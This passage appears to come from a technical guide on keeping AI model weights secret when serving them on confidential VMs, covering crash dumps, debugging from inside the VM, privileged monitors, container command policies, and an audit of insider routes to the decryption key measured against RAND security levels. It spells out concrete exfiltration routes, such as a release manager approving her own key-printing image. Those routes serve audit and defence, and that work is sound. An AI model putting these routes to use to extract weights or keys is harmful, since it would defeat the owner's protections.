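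Encrypting the crash dump with the model owner's public key keeps all the evidence. The owner puts the key in the guest's image, where the measurement covers it. After a crash, Linux passes the dump directly to a program that encrypts it before anything reaches the disk. The host can store the file but cannot read it. The serving operator has to wait for the owner's engineers to examine it, which may take days if the two are separate companies.

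Anyone who has the matching private key can decrypt the dumps without passing an attestation check. The owner should therefore keep the key offline, or let the key-release service send it only to an attested machine set up to analyse crashes. Old dumps also need a deletion date, because if the private key leaks two years later, every dump the host has kept becomes readable.

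## Diagnosing faults from inside the protected machine

When the approved logs don't explain a fault, an engineer has to examine the machine itself. With debugging off, nobody can do that from the host. That leaves five options, from least to most exposure of the weights:

| Option | Who can see the weights or their key | What the attestation report shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug machine with random weights | Nobody, because the real key never reaches it | Debugging on | A spare machine, and time to reproduce the fault |
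| Fixed diagnostic commands | Nobody, if the commands are well designed | Debugging off; the measurement covers the commands | A new image for each new command |
| Privileged monitor inside the guest | Whoever can send it unrestricted requests | Debugging off; the measurement covers the monitor | More code to trust, and changes to the host |
| Approved interactive session | Everyone who controls the session | Debugging off; the measurement shows only that the image allows sessions | Waiting for approval, and a relaunch afterwards |
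| Emergency relaunch with debugging on and real weights | The host | Debugging on | The weights are no longer secret from the host |

### A debug machine with random weights

A debug machine that runs the production software with random weights still exposes the model's size, its structure and the serving code to the host.

The operator should first start this machine exactly as in production, with policy 0x30000 and the GPUs in confidential mode, and confirm that the fault appears. Turning on debugging or developer-tools mode changes timing, which can make some faults disappear. If the fault also occurs in an ordinary VM, engineers can investigate it there with gdb and other standard tools.

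Random weights produce random text, which makes some faults harder to reproduce. A model normally ends an answer with a special token, but one with random weights may produce that token too early or not at all. The operator can avoid this problem by replaying the lengths of real requests and answers. Some large models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Random weights may divide the work among the experts differently than the real weights do, so a fault that occurs only when one expert is overloaded may not appear. A public model of similar design avoids some of these problems, and engineers can check whether its answers make sense.

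### Fixed diagnostic commands

The operator can build a small set of commands into the production image. Useful ones might do the following:

- List the functions that each thread of the model server is running, without their arguments.
- Count the errors on each connection between GPUs.
- Show how much memory each program and each part of the model server is using.
- Run a calculation with a known answer on each GPU and report whether it passed.
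- Compare a checksum of the weights on each GPU with the expected value and report whether they match.

None of these commands accepts a memory address or variable name. A command that printed 32 bytes from any address would help diagnose many more faults, but it could also print the weight key.

A good test of a command is whether the model owner would let the host owner run it. If so, it hardly matters who else gets access to it. However, the operator has to think of the commands in advance, and they need a working kernel, so they will hang if the kernel does.

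### A monitor above the guest's kernel

AMD divides a confidential VM into four privilege levels, from VMPL0 (the highest) to VMPL3. These are separate from the usual division between the kernel and ordinary programs, so a guest can run all of Linux at VMPL1 and keep VMPL0 for software that Linux cannot access.

The processor stores each level's access permissions for each page in the RMP, the table of page owners. As Asad and colleagues explain, only VMPL0 can use a page when the guest first accepts it. VMPL0 then grants access to the other levels with the RMPADJUST instruction. Software can grant only permissions it already has, and only to levels below its own.

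*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) presents a monitor that runs at VMPL0 and lets a guest's owner inspect the guest remotely. It is designed to find intruders who have taken over the guest's kernel, but an engineer could use the same functions to investigate a fault. It extends AMD's SVSM, a small service program that runs at VMPL0 without an operating system. The monitor starts before Linux and doesn't use Linux's network software, so it can answer requests even if Linux never finishes starting.

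An inspection works like this:

1. The engineer runs an analysis program on a trusted computer. It connects to a relay on the host, which forwards encrypted messages to the monitor through a virtual device reserved for VMPL0.
2. The hypervisor switches one of the guest's virtual processors to VMPL0 so that the monitor can run.
3. The two ends authenticate each other. The monitor accepts one particular client certificate. The engineer's program checks an attestation report that contains a hash of the monitor's TLS key. The report also gives the privilege level of the software that requested it, which exposes an impostor at VMPL1.
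4. The engineer asks for a pause. The hypervisor stops Linux, and the monitor clears a bit in Linux's saved registers that the processor needs to run it. A hostile hypervisor therefore cannot restart Linux during the inspection.
5. The program requests pages of memory by address. It can read Linux's page tables in this way and use them to find any process or kernel record.
6. The monitor restores the bit and the hypervisor resumes Linux.

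The monitor can also watch a page, which helps the engineer find what keeps overwriting the wrong data. It removes Linux's permission to write to the page, so the next write stops the guest. After the engineer looks at the guest, the monitor performs the write itself and lets Linux continue. The monitor never restores the permission, so the hypervisor has no chance to disable the watch.

Schwarz and Rossow timed ten inspection tasks, such as listing processes and open files. They compared the results with KVMi, a tool for inspecting unencrypted VMs:

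| Setup | Median time per task | Average overhead |
|---|---|---|
| KVMi, on the same server | 68–151 ms | – |
| 00SEVen, on the same server, without TLS | 65–148 ms | 1.91% |
| 00SEVen, on the same server, with TLS | 65–157 ms | 6.85% |
| 00SEVen, from another machine, with TLS | 69–204 ms | 20.0% |

These pauses are short enough for a machine that is serving users, and an idle monitor doesn't slow the guest. Watching a page slows it far more. Each write to a watched page took about 762 µs with the analysis program on the same server, compared with 13 µs for KVMi. If the model server wrote to the page 1,000 times a second, it would spend about three-quarters of its time waiting.

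The prototype adds about 13,300 lines of code that the owner must trust, including AMD's part. It also needs a modified hypervisor, so an operator who rents servers must persuade the host owner to install one.

The main problem for a model owner is that the monitor can read the weight key as easily as a list of processes. At the measured 0.16 ms per page over TLS on the same server, reading 1 TB of main memory would take about 11 hours, but reading the key would take a single request. Anyone who can authenticate as the client therefore has access equivalent to debug decryption, even though the attestation report correctly shows debugging off. Schwarz and Rossow suggest delivering the client certificate on an encrypted disk. Putting it in the measured image would be better, because the key-release service could then check whose certificate the monitor accepts.

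### Later monitors and Intel's nested guests

Later projects have used VMPL0 to control what the guest runs. VMPL-KMI (2025) checks kernel modules as Linux loads them. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) extended the idea to ordinary programs. Before a program file or shared library can run, a monitor at VMPL0 compares its hash with a list of rules and records the decision in a log that outsiders can verify.

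An operator could use this to limit an engineer with shell access to approved tools. However, the check covers program files and libraries, so an approved Python interpreter would probably still run any script the engineer wrote.

TD partitioning is Intel's counterpart to AMD's privilege levels. Intel (2026) describes a confidential VM that contains a main VM, called L1, and up to three nested guests. L1 can read and write all the private memory and controls what each nested guest can access. A monitor in L1 could therefore inspect Linux and the model server running in a nested guest. The host's access to the nested guests still depends on the debug attribute.

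Intel leaves L1 to measure and attest the nested guests. A nested guest can call only one of the TDX module's functions, which it uses to communicate with the host, and only if L1 allows it. The model server therefore cannot request its own attestation report and has to rely on L1.

Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *RealmEye* that they knew of no published inspection tool for TDX. Their own tool, for Arm's confidential VMs, runs outside the guest in the trusted software that manages it. In tests, the tool found a process that a rootkit had hidden from the guest's own tools. They tested it only on a simulator because no commercial hardware was available.

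RealmEye can also scan at times the host cannot predict. With 00SEVen, the host sees each request arrive and could warn an intruder to hide. Unpredictable timing matters less for repairs, since a memory leak is no harder to find when the host knows a scan is coming.

A full RealmEye scan returns only 16 bytes: the number of processes and a status code. A monitor limited to output like this would expose as little as a fixed diagnostic command and would keep working when the guest's kernel hangs. But RealmEye also accepts requests from the host to read individual pieces of memory. Qu and colleagues say that the host sees only encrypted results. Without that encryption, the host could use these requests to read the memory of every guest, whatever its debug setting.

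### Which commands a container policy allows

Many operators run programs in containers, which Kubernetes groups into pods. Kata Containers gives each pod its own VM. Inside the VM, a program called the Kata agent carries out requests from the host, which can include running any command in a container. On a confidential VM, this could give the host owner a shell in the same VM as the model server.

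A policy inside the guest therefore controls which requests the Kata agent accepts. Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* describes a policy that lists the expected calls and their parameters, as well as the calls it blocks. Three requests are especially relevant to debugging:

| Request | What it lets the host do |
|---|---|
| ExecProcessRequest | Run a command in a container |
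| ReadStreamRequest | Read a program's output |
| SetPolicyRequest | Replace the policy |

According to Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*, the default policy is permissive, but the base policy recommended for confidential containers forbids all three. Forbidding policy changes matters because the host might otherwise switch to a looser policy after the guest had received the weight key.

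Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, explain how to tie the policy to the attestation report. Many workloads share the same guest image, but each has its own policy, so the host supplies the policy at launch. The policy's hash goes into a signed field of the report, called HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP and MRCONFIGID on TDX. The guest checks that the policy it received matches the hash.

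The launch measurement does not change with the policy, so the release rule for SEV-SNP needs one more condition:

```
if cpu.host_data != APPROVED_POLICY_HASH:   refuse "wrong command policy"
```

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kata pods in confidential VMs, has a separate policy for releasing secrets. A strict command policy protects the weight key only if the release policy requires that command policy. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, enforces this link automatically by treating the command policy as the workload's identity and denying a certificate to any pod whose policy is unlisted.

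Red Hat has also planned a restrictive default policy that a developer can override for a single pod, for example to read its logs. The override would change the policy's hash, so a service that checks the hash would withhold the weight key. The override is therefore useful on a debug machine, where the real key isn't needed.

A policy can also allow only particular commands, which is a convenient way to offer the fixed diagnostic commands. The host must be able to read their output, so the model owner should check that this permission doesn't also expose the model server's ordinary output.

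An attestation report can confirm which policy is in force, but not that the policy is sound. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In github.com/kata-containers/kata-containers* describes a policy that let the host copy files anywhere inside a shared directory and checked only the destination path. The same request could create a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, so data written to a path inside the directory could end up outside it.

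### Interactive sessions that need several approvals

Some faults need an engineer who can follow up each clue with a new question. An image could allow this through a session that nobody can open alone:

1. The engineer writes a request that names the machine, the reason and a time limit.
2. Someone at the serving operator and someone at the model owner each sign it.
3. The guest checks both signatures against public keys in the measured image, so the host cannot open a session itself.
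4. The operator stops sending user requests to the machine, and the guest opens a shell and records everything that appears in it.
5. When the time is up, the operator destroys the guest and launches a new one from the approved image.

The last step is necessary because the engineer could have left a backdoor that the launch measurement would not show.

On TDX, the guest can make a debug session visible in later attestation reports by adding a hash to one of the registers that record what it loads after launch. It does this before opening the shell. Nobody in the guest can undo the change, so the key-release service can refuse the machine from then on. On SEV-SNP, a virtual TPM (a software version of a security chip) running at VMPL0 can keep the same kind of record.

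The operator should remove the weights before the debugging session if the fault can be diagnosed without them. Resetting the GPUs wipes their memory, and the guest can then load random weights in the same machine. The engineer needs the real weights only if the fault does not occur with the random ones.

### Why an emergency relaunch rarely helps

An operator facing a serious outage may want to relaunch a machine with the real weights under policy 0xB0000, which allows debugging. Someone would have to relax the key-release rule during the outage, and the host could then read the weight key. The engineers would also lose the failed guest's memory and have to wait for the fault to recur.

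The operator can usually restore the service before finding the fault, by restarting the approved image on another server and investigating later. If engineers need both the real weights and host debugging, the model owner can run the test on a server in its own building. Host debugging then exposes the weights only to the owner's staff and to anyone who has broken into that server.

### Five faults

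| Fault | Debug machine | Fixed commands | Privileged monitor | If the fault remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure before the network is up | Good, since the weights are rarely involved | Only through the serial console | Good, because it starts before Linux | Relaunch with more detailed logs and no weight key |
| Hang | Good if the same requests trigger it | Function names help while the kernel still responds | Good, because it can read every stack and register | Approved session |
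| Wrong numerical results | Good for a faulty GPU or calculation | GPU test and weight checksum | Poor, because it cannot read GPU memory | Test with real weights on the owner's server |
| GPU link error | Good if it uses the same server | Error counts for each link | Limited to the driver's records | Replace the suspect part |
| Slow memory leak | Good if the test runs long enough | Memory use by program and by part of the code | Good for leaks in main memory | Approved session |

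Failures that happen before the network is up are the easiest to investigate safely, because the guest has not yet received the weight key and can print detailed messages to the console without exposing the weights.

A GPU link error usually comes from one cable, connector or chip, so a test with random weights on a different server may never reproduce it. The operator should take the faulty server out of service and run the test on that server.

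Wrong numerical results are the hardest case. The checksum can rule out damaged weights, and the GPU test may find a faulty chip. But some errors depend on the exact weights, such as when a single value is too large for the number format. These errors would not show up on a debug machine, and the monitor would probably not help either.

Diagnosing a slow memory leak depends more on time than on access. If memory use grows by 1 GB a day, operators can leave a debug machine running for a week while they restart the production machines every few days.

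### Is a root shell an equivalent decryption path?

Like any access from inside the guest, a shell with full root (Linux administrator) access bypasses both the memory encryption and the debug setting. Its user can attach a debugger to the model server and read the weight key while the files are loading, or alter the server afterwards to copy the weights back from the GPUs.

Wiping the weight key after loading doesn't keep it from someone with root access, who can request a new attestation report containing a public key of their choice. The report will show the approved measurement with debugging off, so a key-release service that accepts it will send the weight key again. The service can prevent this by releasing the weight key only once per launch, or by refusing machines whose reports show that someone has opened a session.

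Some arrangements limit what root can take. If decryption runs in a separate VM, as suggested earlier, root in the serving guest can get the weights but not the key to the stored files. An account called root inside a restricted container may not be able to reach the model server at all. If it can't, access to that account isn't equivalent to being able to decrypt the weights, as long as the restrictions hold.

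Defenders of root access can fairly reply that approval, recording and narrow commands change who can use it and for what, but the three measures do different things.

Approval stops one dishonest employee from acting alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends limiting how many people can unilaterally access a model's weights. But the people who approve a session cannot control what the engineer does in it. An engineer can read the key in a few seconds and photograph its 64 characters on the screen.

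Recording a debug session helps an investigator afterwards and may deter theft, but it can't recover a copied key. Root can tamper with a recorder in the same guest, so the recorder should run at VMPL0 or send each line out of the guest immediately. If the engineer displays the key, the recording will contain it and need the same protection as a core dump.

Restricting engineers to narrow commands can remove the decryption path altogether. An engineer who can only count link errors, for example, cannot request the key. Shah and colleagues also favour this approach, proposing interfaces that support ordinary machine-learning work and that the developer can then secure. Approval and recording limit who can use the path and make misuse easier to detect, but they do not remove it.

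An approved session is still safer than host debugging with the same approvals. Software measured by the model owner checks the signatures before letting anyone into a session. With host debugging, the host owner runs the commands and could ignore the approval procedure without the model owner finding out.

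## Auditing a deployment for remaining decryption routes

An audit looks for equivalent decryption paths that the designers missed or that somebody has opened since. The one below has four steps:

1. List everyone and everything with power over the serving image, the key, the guest, its output or the hardware.
2. For each entry, trace the shortest route to the plaintext weights and name the check that should block it.
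3. Run tests that ought to fail, to find out whether the checks work.
4. Count the people who can still get the weights alone, make repairs, and run the tests again.

The cluster, staff numbers and test results in this worked example are hypothetical. The model owner itself serves the trillion-parameter model on 12 rented AMD servers, each with eight B200 GPUs.

### Who has a route to the weights

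An auditor can start with NVIDIA's trust model, which lists seven parties and describes what each one controls, what the others rely on it for, and what it must not have. The platform operator, for instance, controls firmware, storage and monitoring but must not have the model's keys. The auditor also needs a finer list of individual accounts and machines, because one person may hold powers meant for two separate parties. The best sources for this list are access settings, key policies and door records, since an organisation chart won't show a forgotten administrator account.

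| Who | Number | Shortest route to the weights | Check that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who can change the serving image | 25 | Add code that sends out the key | Another engineer reviews each change |
| Build-server administrators | 4 | Swap the reviewed program for an altered one | None |
| Release managers, who approve measurements | 3 | Approve an image of their own | None |
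| Key-service administrators | 2 | Edit the release rule or export the key | None |
| Staff who read logs, metrics and crash reports | 30 | Find the key in one of them | Content rules |
| On-call engineers, who run the fixed diagnostic commands | 10 | Make a command return memory contents | Command policy in the guest |
| Host administrators | 40 | Launch the guest with debugging on, or the GPUs in developer-tools mode | Release rule |
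| Host technicians | 12 | Fit a recording device to the memory, with an administrator's help | Locks and cameras |

Nobody in the example holds two of these jobs, and nobody can log in to the guest. The audit assumes that everyone listed can get the encrypted weight files.

Three rows have no check. For a release manager, the route is short:

1. She writes a guest program that receives the weight key and prints it.
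2. She adds the program's measurement to the approved list.
3. She rents a suitable server from any provider and launches the program with debugging off and the GPUs in confidential mode.
4. The key-release service finds every condition met and sends the key.

SEV-SNP works correctly throughout. If the service accepted only chips on an agreed list, she would have to run the program on one of the 12 servers, where a colleague might notice it.

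The list should also include copies of the weights outside the cluster, such as those on the training machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that a less secure extra copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system, and that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users full access to the weights.

### Tests that should fail

The auditor should test with a dummy key, because a faulty rule may release the key during the test. The owner stores the dummy key in the production key-release service, under the same rule as the real key, and it decrypts only dummy weights. A separate test service can't replace the production one, because its rule may differ.

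Each test guest should differ from an approved guest in only one respect. If the auditor launches an unapproved image with debugging on, the service will refuse it as an unknown image and may never check the debug bit. The auditor therefore has to verify the reason for each refusal.

| Test | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Approved guest with correct settings | The service releases the dummy key | The service may be refusing everyone, so the later refusals prove nothing |
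| Same guest, launched with policy 0xB0000 | Refused: debugging on | The rule ignores the debug bit or reads it backwards, so the host can read the key |
| Same guest, with one GPU in developer-tools mode | Refused: wrong or unknown GPU state | The service does not check every GPU, and the host may be able to read weights on the one it missed |
| Same guest, on a server with firmware 22 when the minimum is 24 | Refused: old firmware | The host can use flaws that AMD has already fixed |
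| Crash of a server that holds marked dummy weights | The mark appears in no outgoing channel | Readers of that channel can get part of the weights, or the key |
| Command outside the approved set | The guest refuses it and records the attempt | Someone can run their own code next to the model server |
| Approval of an image by one release manager | The image stays unapproved | That person can decrypt the weights alone |

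For the GPU test, the auditor should change the eighth GPU's mode rather than the first's, because a poorly written program may check only the first report. If the guest won't start with mixed modes, the auditor has to change all eight. A further test covers the guest's own check. The guest obtains the dummy key properly, the host resets a GPU into developer-tools mode, and the guest then tries to load the weights again. The key-release service isn't involved in this second load, so the startup script itself has to refuse it.

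A server may refuse old firmware once it has the new version, so the operator should keep one server on the old version when updating the others. If no such server is available, the auditor can briefly raise the dummy key's minimum to 25. This tests whether the comparison works, but not whether 24 is a safe minimum for the real key.

The crash test needs a mark that will be recognizable even in a small excerpt. The auditor can repeat a random 32-byte string every 4 KB in the dummy weights, so that almost any page of leaked weights will include a copy. The dummy key is a second mark. The auditor crashes the model server once while it is loading and once while it is answering requests, then crashes the guest's kernel.

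The search has to check every channel's output where it arrives, because encryption would hide the mark in network traffic. It should also unpack compressed files and look for the mark written as text, such as in hexadecimal. Planting a mark in a log tests whether the search works. Even a good search will miss a mark that a program has split between several counters, so auditors still need to review each metric.

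Crashes reveal accidental leaks. To find deliberate ones, RAND suggests placing among the weights a program that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address, and having a team search by hand for other ways out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for exfiltration tests but leaves their frequency to each organisation. It is an early draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after RAND's highest security level.

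For the command test, the auditor tries to open a shell in the guest from the host, then gives an approved command an unexpected argument. The auditor also needs to test approved commands in series. RAND gives the example of code that returns the weight at a given position, which a user can run repeatedly to get every weight. A checksum command that accepts a range has the same fault, because a user can request the checksum of one byte at a time.

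There may also be ways around a two-person rule. RAND mentions features that force a change through, direct access to the underlying files, and flaws in the approval software. The auditor should at least try to force an approval and edit the list of measurements directly.

### The worked result

Suppose the debug, crash and approval tests fail and the other four pass. The service releases the dummy key to a guest with policy 0xB0000. When the model server crashes while loading, it prints its settings, including the dummy key, to the error log. One release manager can approve an image alone.

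The owner adds the missing debug check to the rule and stops the server from printing its settings. An earlier crash may have written the real key to the same log, and past debug launches may also have exposed it, so the owner has to create a new key, re-encrypt the weights with it, and search the key-release service's records for policies with the debug bit set.

The table counts the people who can get the weights without help from anyone else on the list:

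| | Before repairs | Debug check and log repaired | Approvals and key custody changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrators | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Log readers | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Build-server administrators | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Release managers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Key-service administrators | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 9 | 0 |

Closing the host debug route stops the 40 host administrators from decrypting the weights, but the nine people who build images, approve them and release keys still can. After the first repairs, only these nine can decrypt the weights without anyone else's help. They all work for the model owner, which can vet them. However, a thief still needs to bribe or hack only one of them, and their jobs are easy to identify.

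Pipelines that automate all of this concentrate the power further. In the system Patidar and colleagues describe, a single pipeline prepares each guest's image, calculates its expected measurement, and stores that measurement in the key service with the guest's disk key. This prevents copying errors, but an intruder who controlled the pipeline could alter the image, and the key service would accept the altered image's measurement as correct.

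### Taking the power away from single people

The last column of the table depends on four remedies, none of which is enough alone.

Requiring several approvers stops a release manager from acting alone. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code. To defend against state-backed attackers, it also recommends a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls two employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The wait also delays urgent repairs. Thiergart and colleagues want any operation on the weights or their keys to require two people, one of them from the most closely vetted group of staff.

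They suggest enforcing this with split knowledge, which means that no one person holds the whole key. One method treats the key as a number *K*, picks a random number *a*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key. Three custodians receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two of these values determine the line and therefore *K*. For example, *K* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) (mod *p*). One value alone fits every possible key equally well, so a single custodian learns nothing.

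Split knowledge works well for a backup of the weight key but is less practical for everyday key releases, because two custodians would have to be available whenever one of the 12 servers restarted.

If two approvers both approve a measurement that the build server produced, neither knows whether the server altered the program. A reproducible build solves this because anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. A second team can build the image on its own machines, calculate the measurement, and compare it with the server's. NVIDIA says high-assurance deployments may require evidence of reproducible builds, along with source review and outside audits.

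A matching build shows that the image came from the source code, but the source code may be malicious. Both teams may also use the same compromised compiler or library and get identical compromised files. Closed-source parts, such as much of NVIDIA's software, can't be rebuilt. RAND recommends the third level of SLSA, a set of standards for software supply chains, against state-backed attackers. But it notes that SLSA covers how a program was built, and does not rule out malicious source code or check the libraries the program uses.

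A public log of approved images makes secret approvals harder. The owner can add entries, but anyone who keeps a copy will notice if an old entry changes or disappears. If the key-release service accepts only images in the log, a release manager cannot use a private image without leaving a record. Her program needs only seconds to copy the key, so the record alone doesn't stop her, but combined with the 24-hour wait, it gives everybody else a day to object.

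Outsiders can inspect an image only if the owner publishes it. Apple does, but a model owner may want to keep its serving code secret and publish only hashes. An outsider could then see that an unexplained image existed, but not what it did. This may not matter much for weights, since a leak harms the owner. A log monitored by the owner's security team or an outside auditor could provide most of the same protection as public inspection. RAND recommends sending logs over a one-way connection to an otherwise isolated network so that insiders can't edit them.

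Giving the image and the key separate owners is often the cheapest remedy, but splitting the staff into two teams achieves little unless each team needs the other's consent to act. Otherwise, the image team could still approve a malicious image, and the key team could still change the key release rule. In the worked cluster, the key team rebuilds every image and signs its measurement, and the image team signs every change to the release rule.

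If the key service ran on an ordinary server, its administrators could read the key from memory. The service therefore has to run in its own confidential VM or in dedicated key-storage hardware. If it runs in a confidential VM, the same two-team rule applies to approving that VM's image.

A release manager and a key-service administrator could still get the weights by cooperating, and so could a host administrator and a technician. Any two of the 25 engineers (300 pairs) could also do it if one wrote a hidden backdoor and the other reviewed it. Approvers who only compare hashes would let the backdoor through, so at least one of them has to read the changes.

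### What the audit cannot establish

A passed test shows only that a check worked in one case. It can't show that nobody copied the key last year.

The audit also can't rule out unknown flaws in the chips. Before the discovery of BreakFAST, a vulnerable server could have passed every test above. An auditor can check a chip's firmware version but usually can't examine everything that runs on the chip, and parts of AMD's and NVIDIA's chips have no public documentation. RAND wants source-code audits for all hardware in systems that must stop state-backed attackers, and calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap".

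The GPU tests give little assurance if the host has broken SEV-SNP. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory isolation and code checks of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's TEE. They add that current AI chips have no defence against composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. Testing commands in sequence finds simple cases, but nobody can try every combination.

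Physical inspection has a similar limit. An auditor who finds no device on the memory today knows nothing about tomorrow.

### Which attackers the result would stop

RAND divides attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. It developed the levels with the help of 32 expert interviews. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the framework to the ideas behind AI models and kept five levels. The table applies the levels for model weights, as revised in June 2024, to the cluster after all the repairs:

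| Level | Attackers it should stop | The repaired cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Yes |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Partly |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | No |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No |

These verdicts cover only the routes in the audit. RAND's levels also include email security, staff training and much else, so an audit like this can show that a company falls short of a level but not that it meets one.

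At SL3, RAND limits the ability to copy the weights to 20 people. After the first repairs, nine people still had that ability, well under the limit. The deployment failed the standard anyway, because RAND also wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. The later remedies are designed to meet this requirement, provided that an executive is among the approvers.

SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. A criminal group attacking from outside faces two layers, because it has to break into the host and then defeat SEV-SNP. A dishonest host administrator already has access to the host, so only SEV-SNP protects the weights, and published attacks show that it can fail. The repaired cluster would therefore probably stop an outside group or a single dishonest employee of the model owner, but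 its protection against the host owner's staff is weaker than SL3 requires.

RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, but the cluster does not meet its conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it, whereas the cluster's key comes from a separate service. The code inside may output only the model's responses, which, read literally, forbids even the approved logs and metrics.

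SL4 also includes a hardware-enforced limit on total output. RAND's example is 5% of the size of the weights per year, which for a 1 TB model is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kB per second. At the 20 kB per second estimated earlier, the answers from one of the 12 servers would be nearly 13 times the limit. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. They don't look practical for a busy public service with a model this size.

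SL5 is further away, and in 2024 RAND judged it impossible to reach at the time. The SL5 benchmark puts security so far ahead of availability that it bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more optimistic, saying that companies can build SL5 facilities for running trained models with today's proven technologies. These would be purpose-built sites with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.
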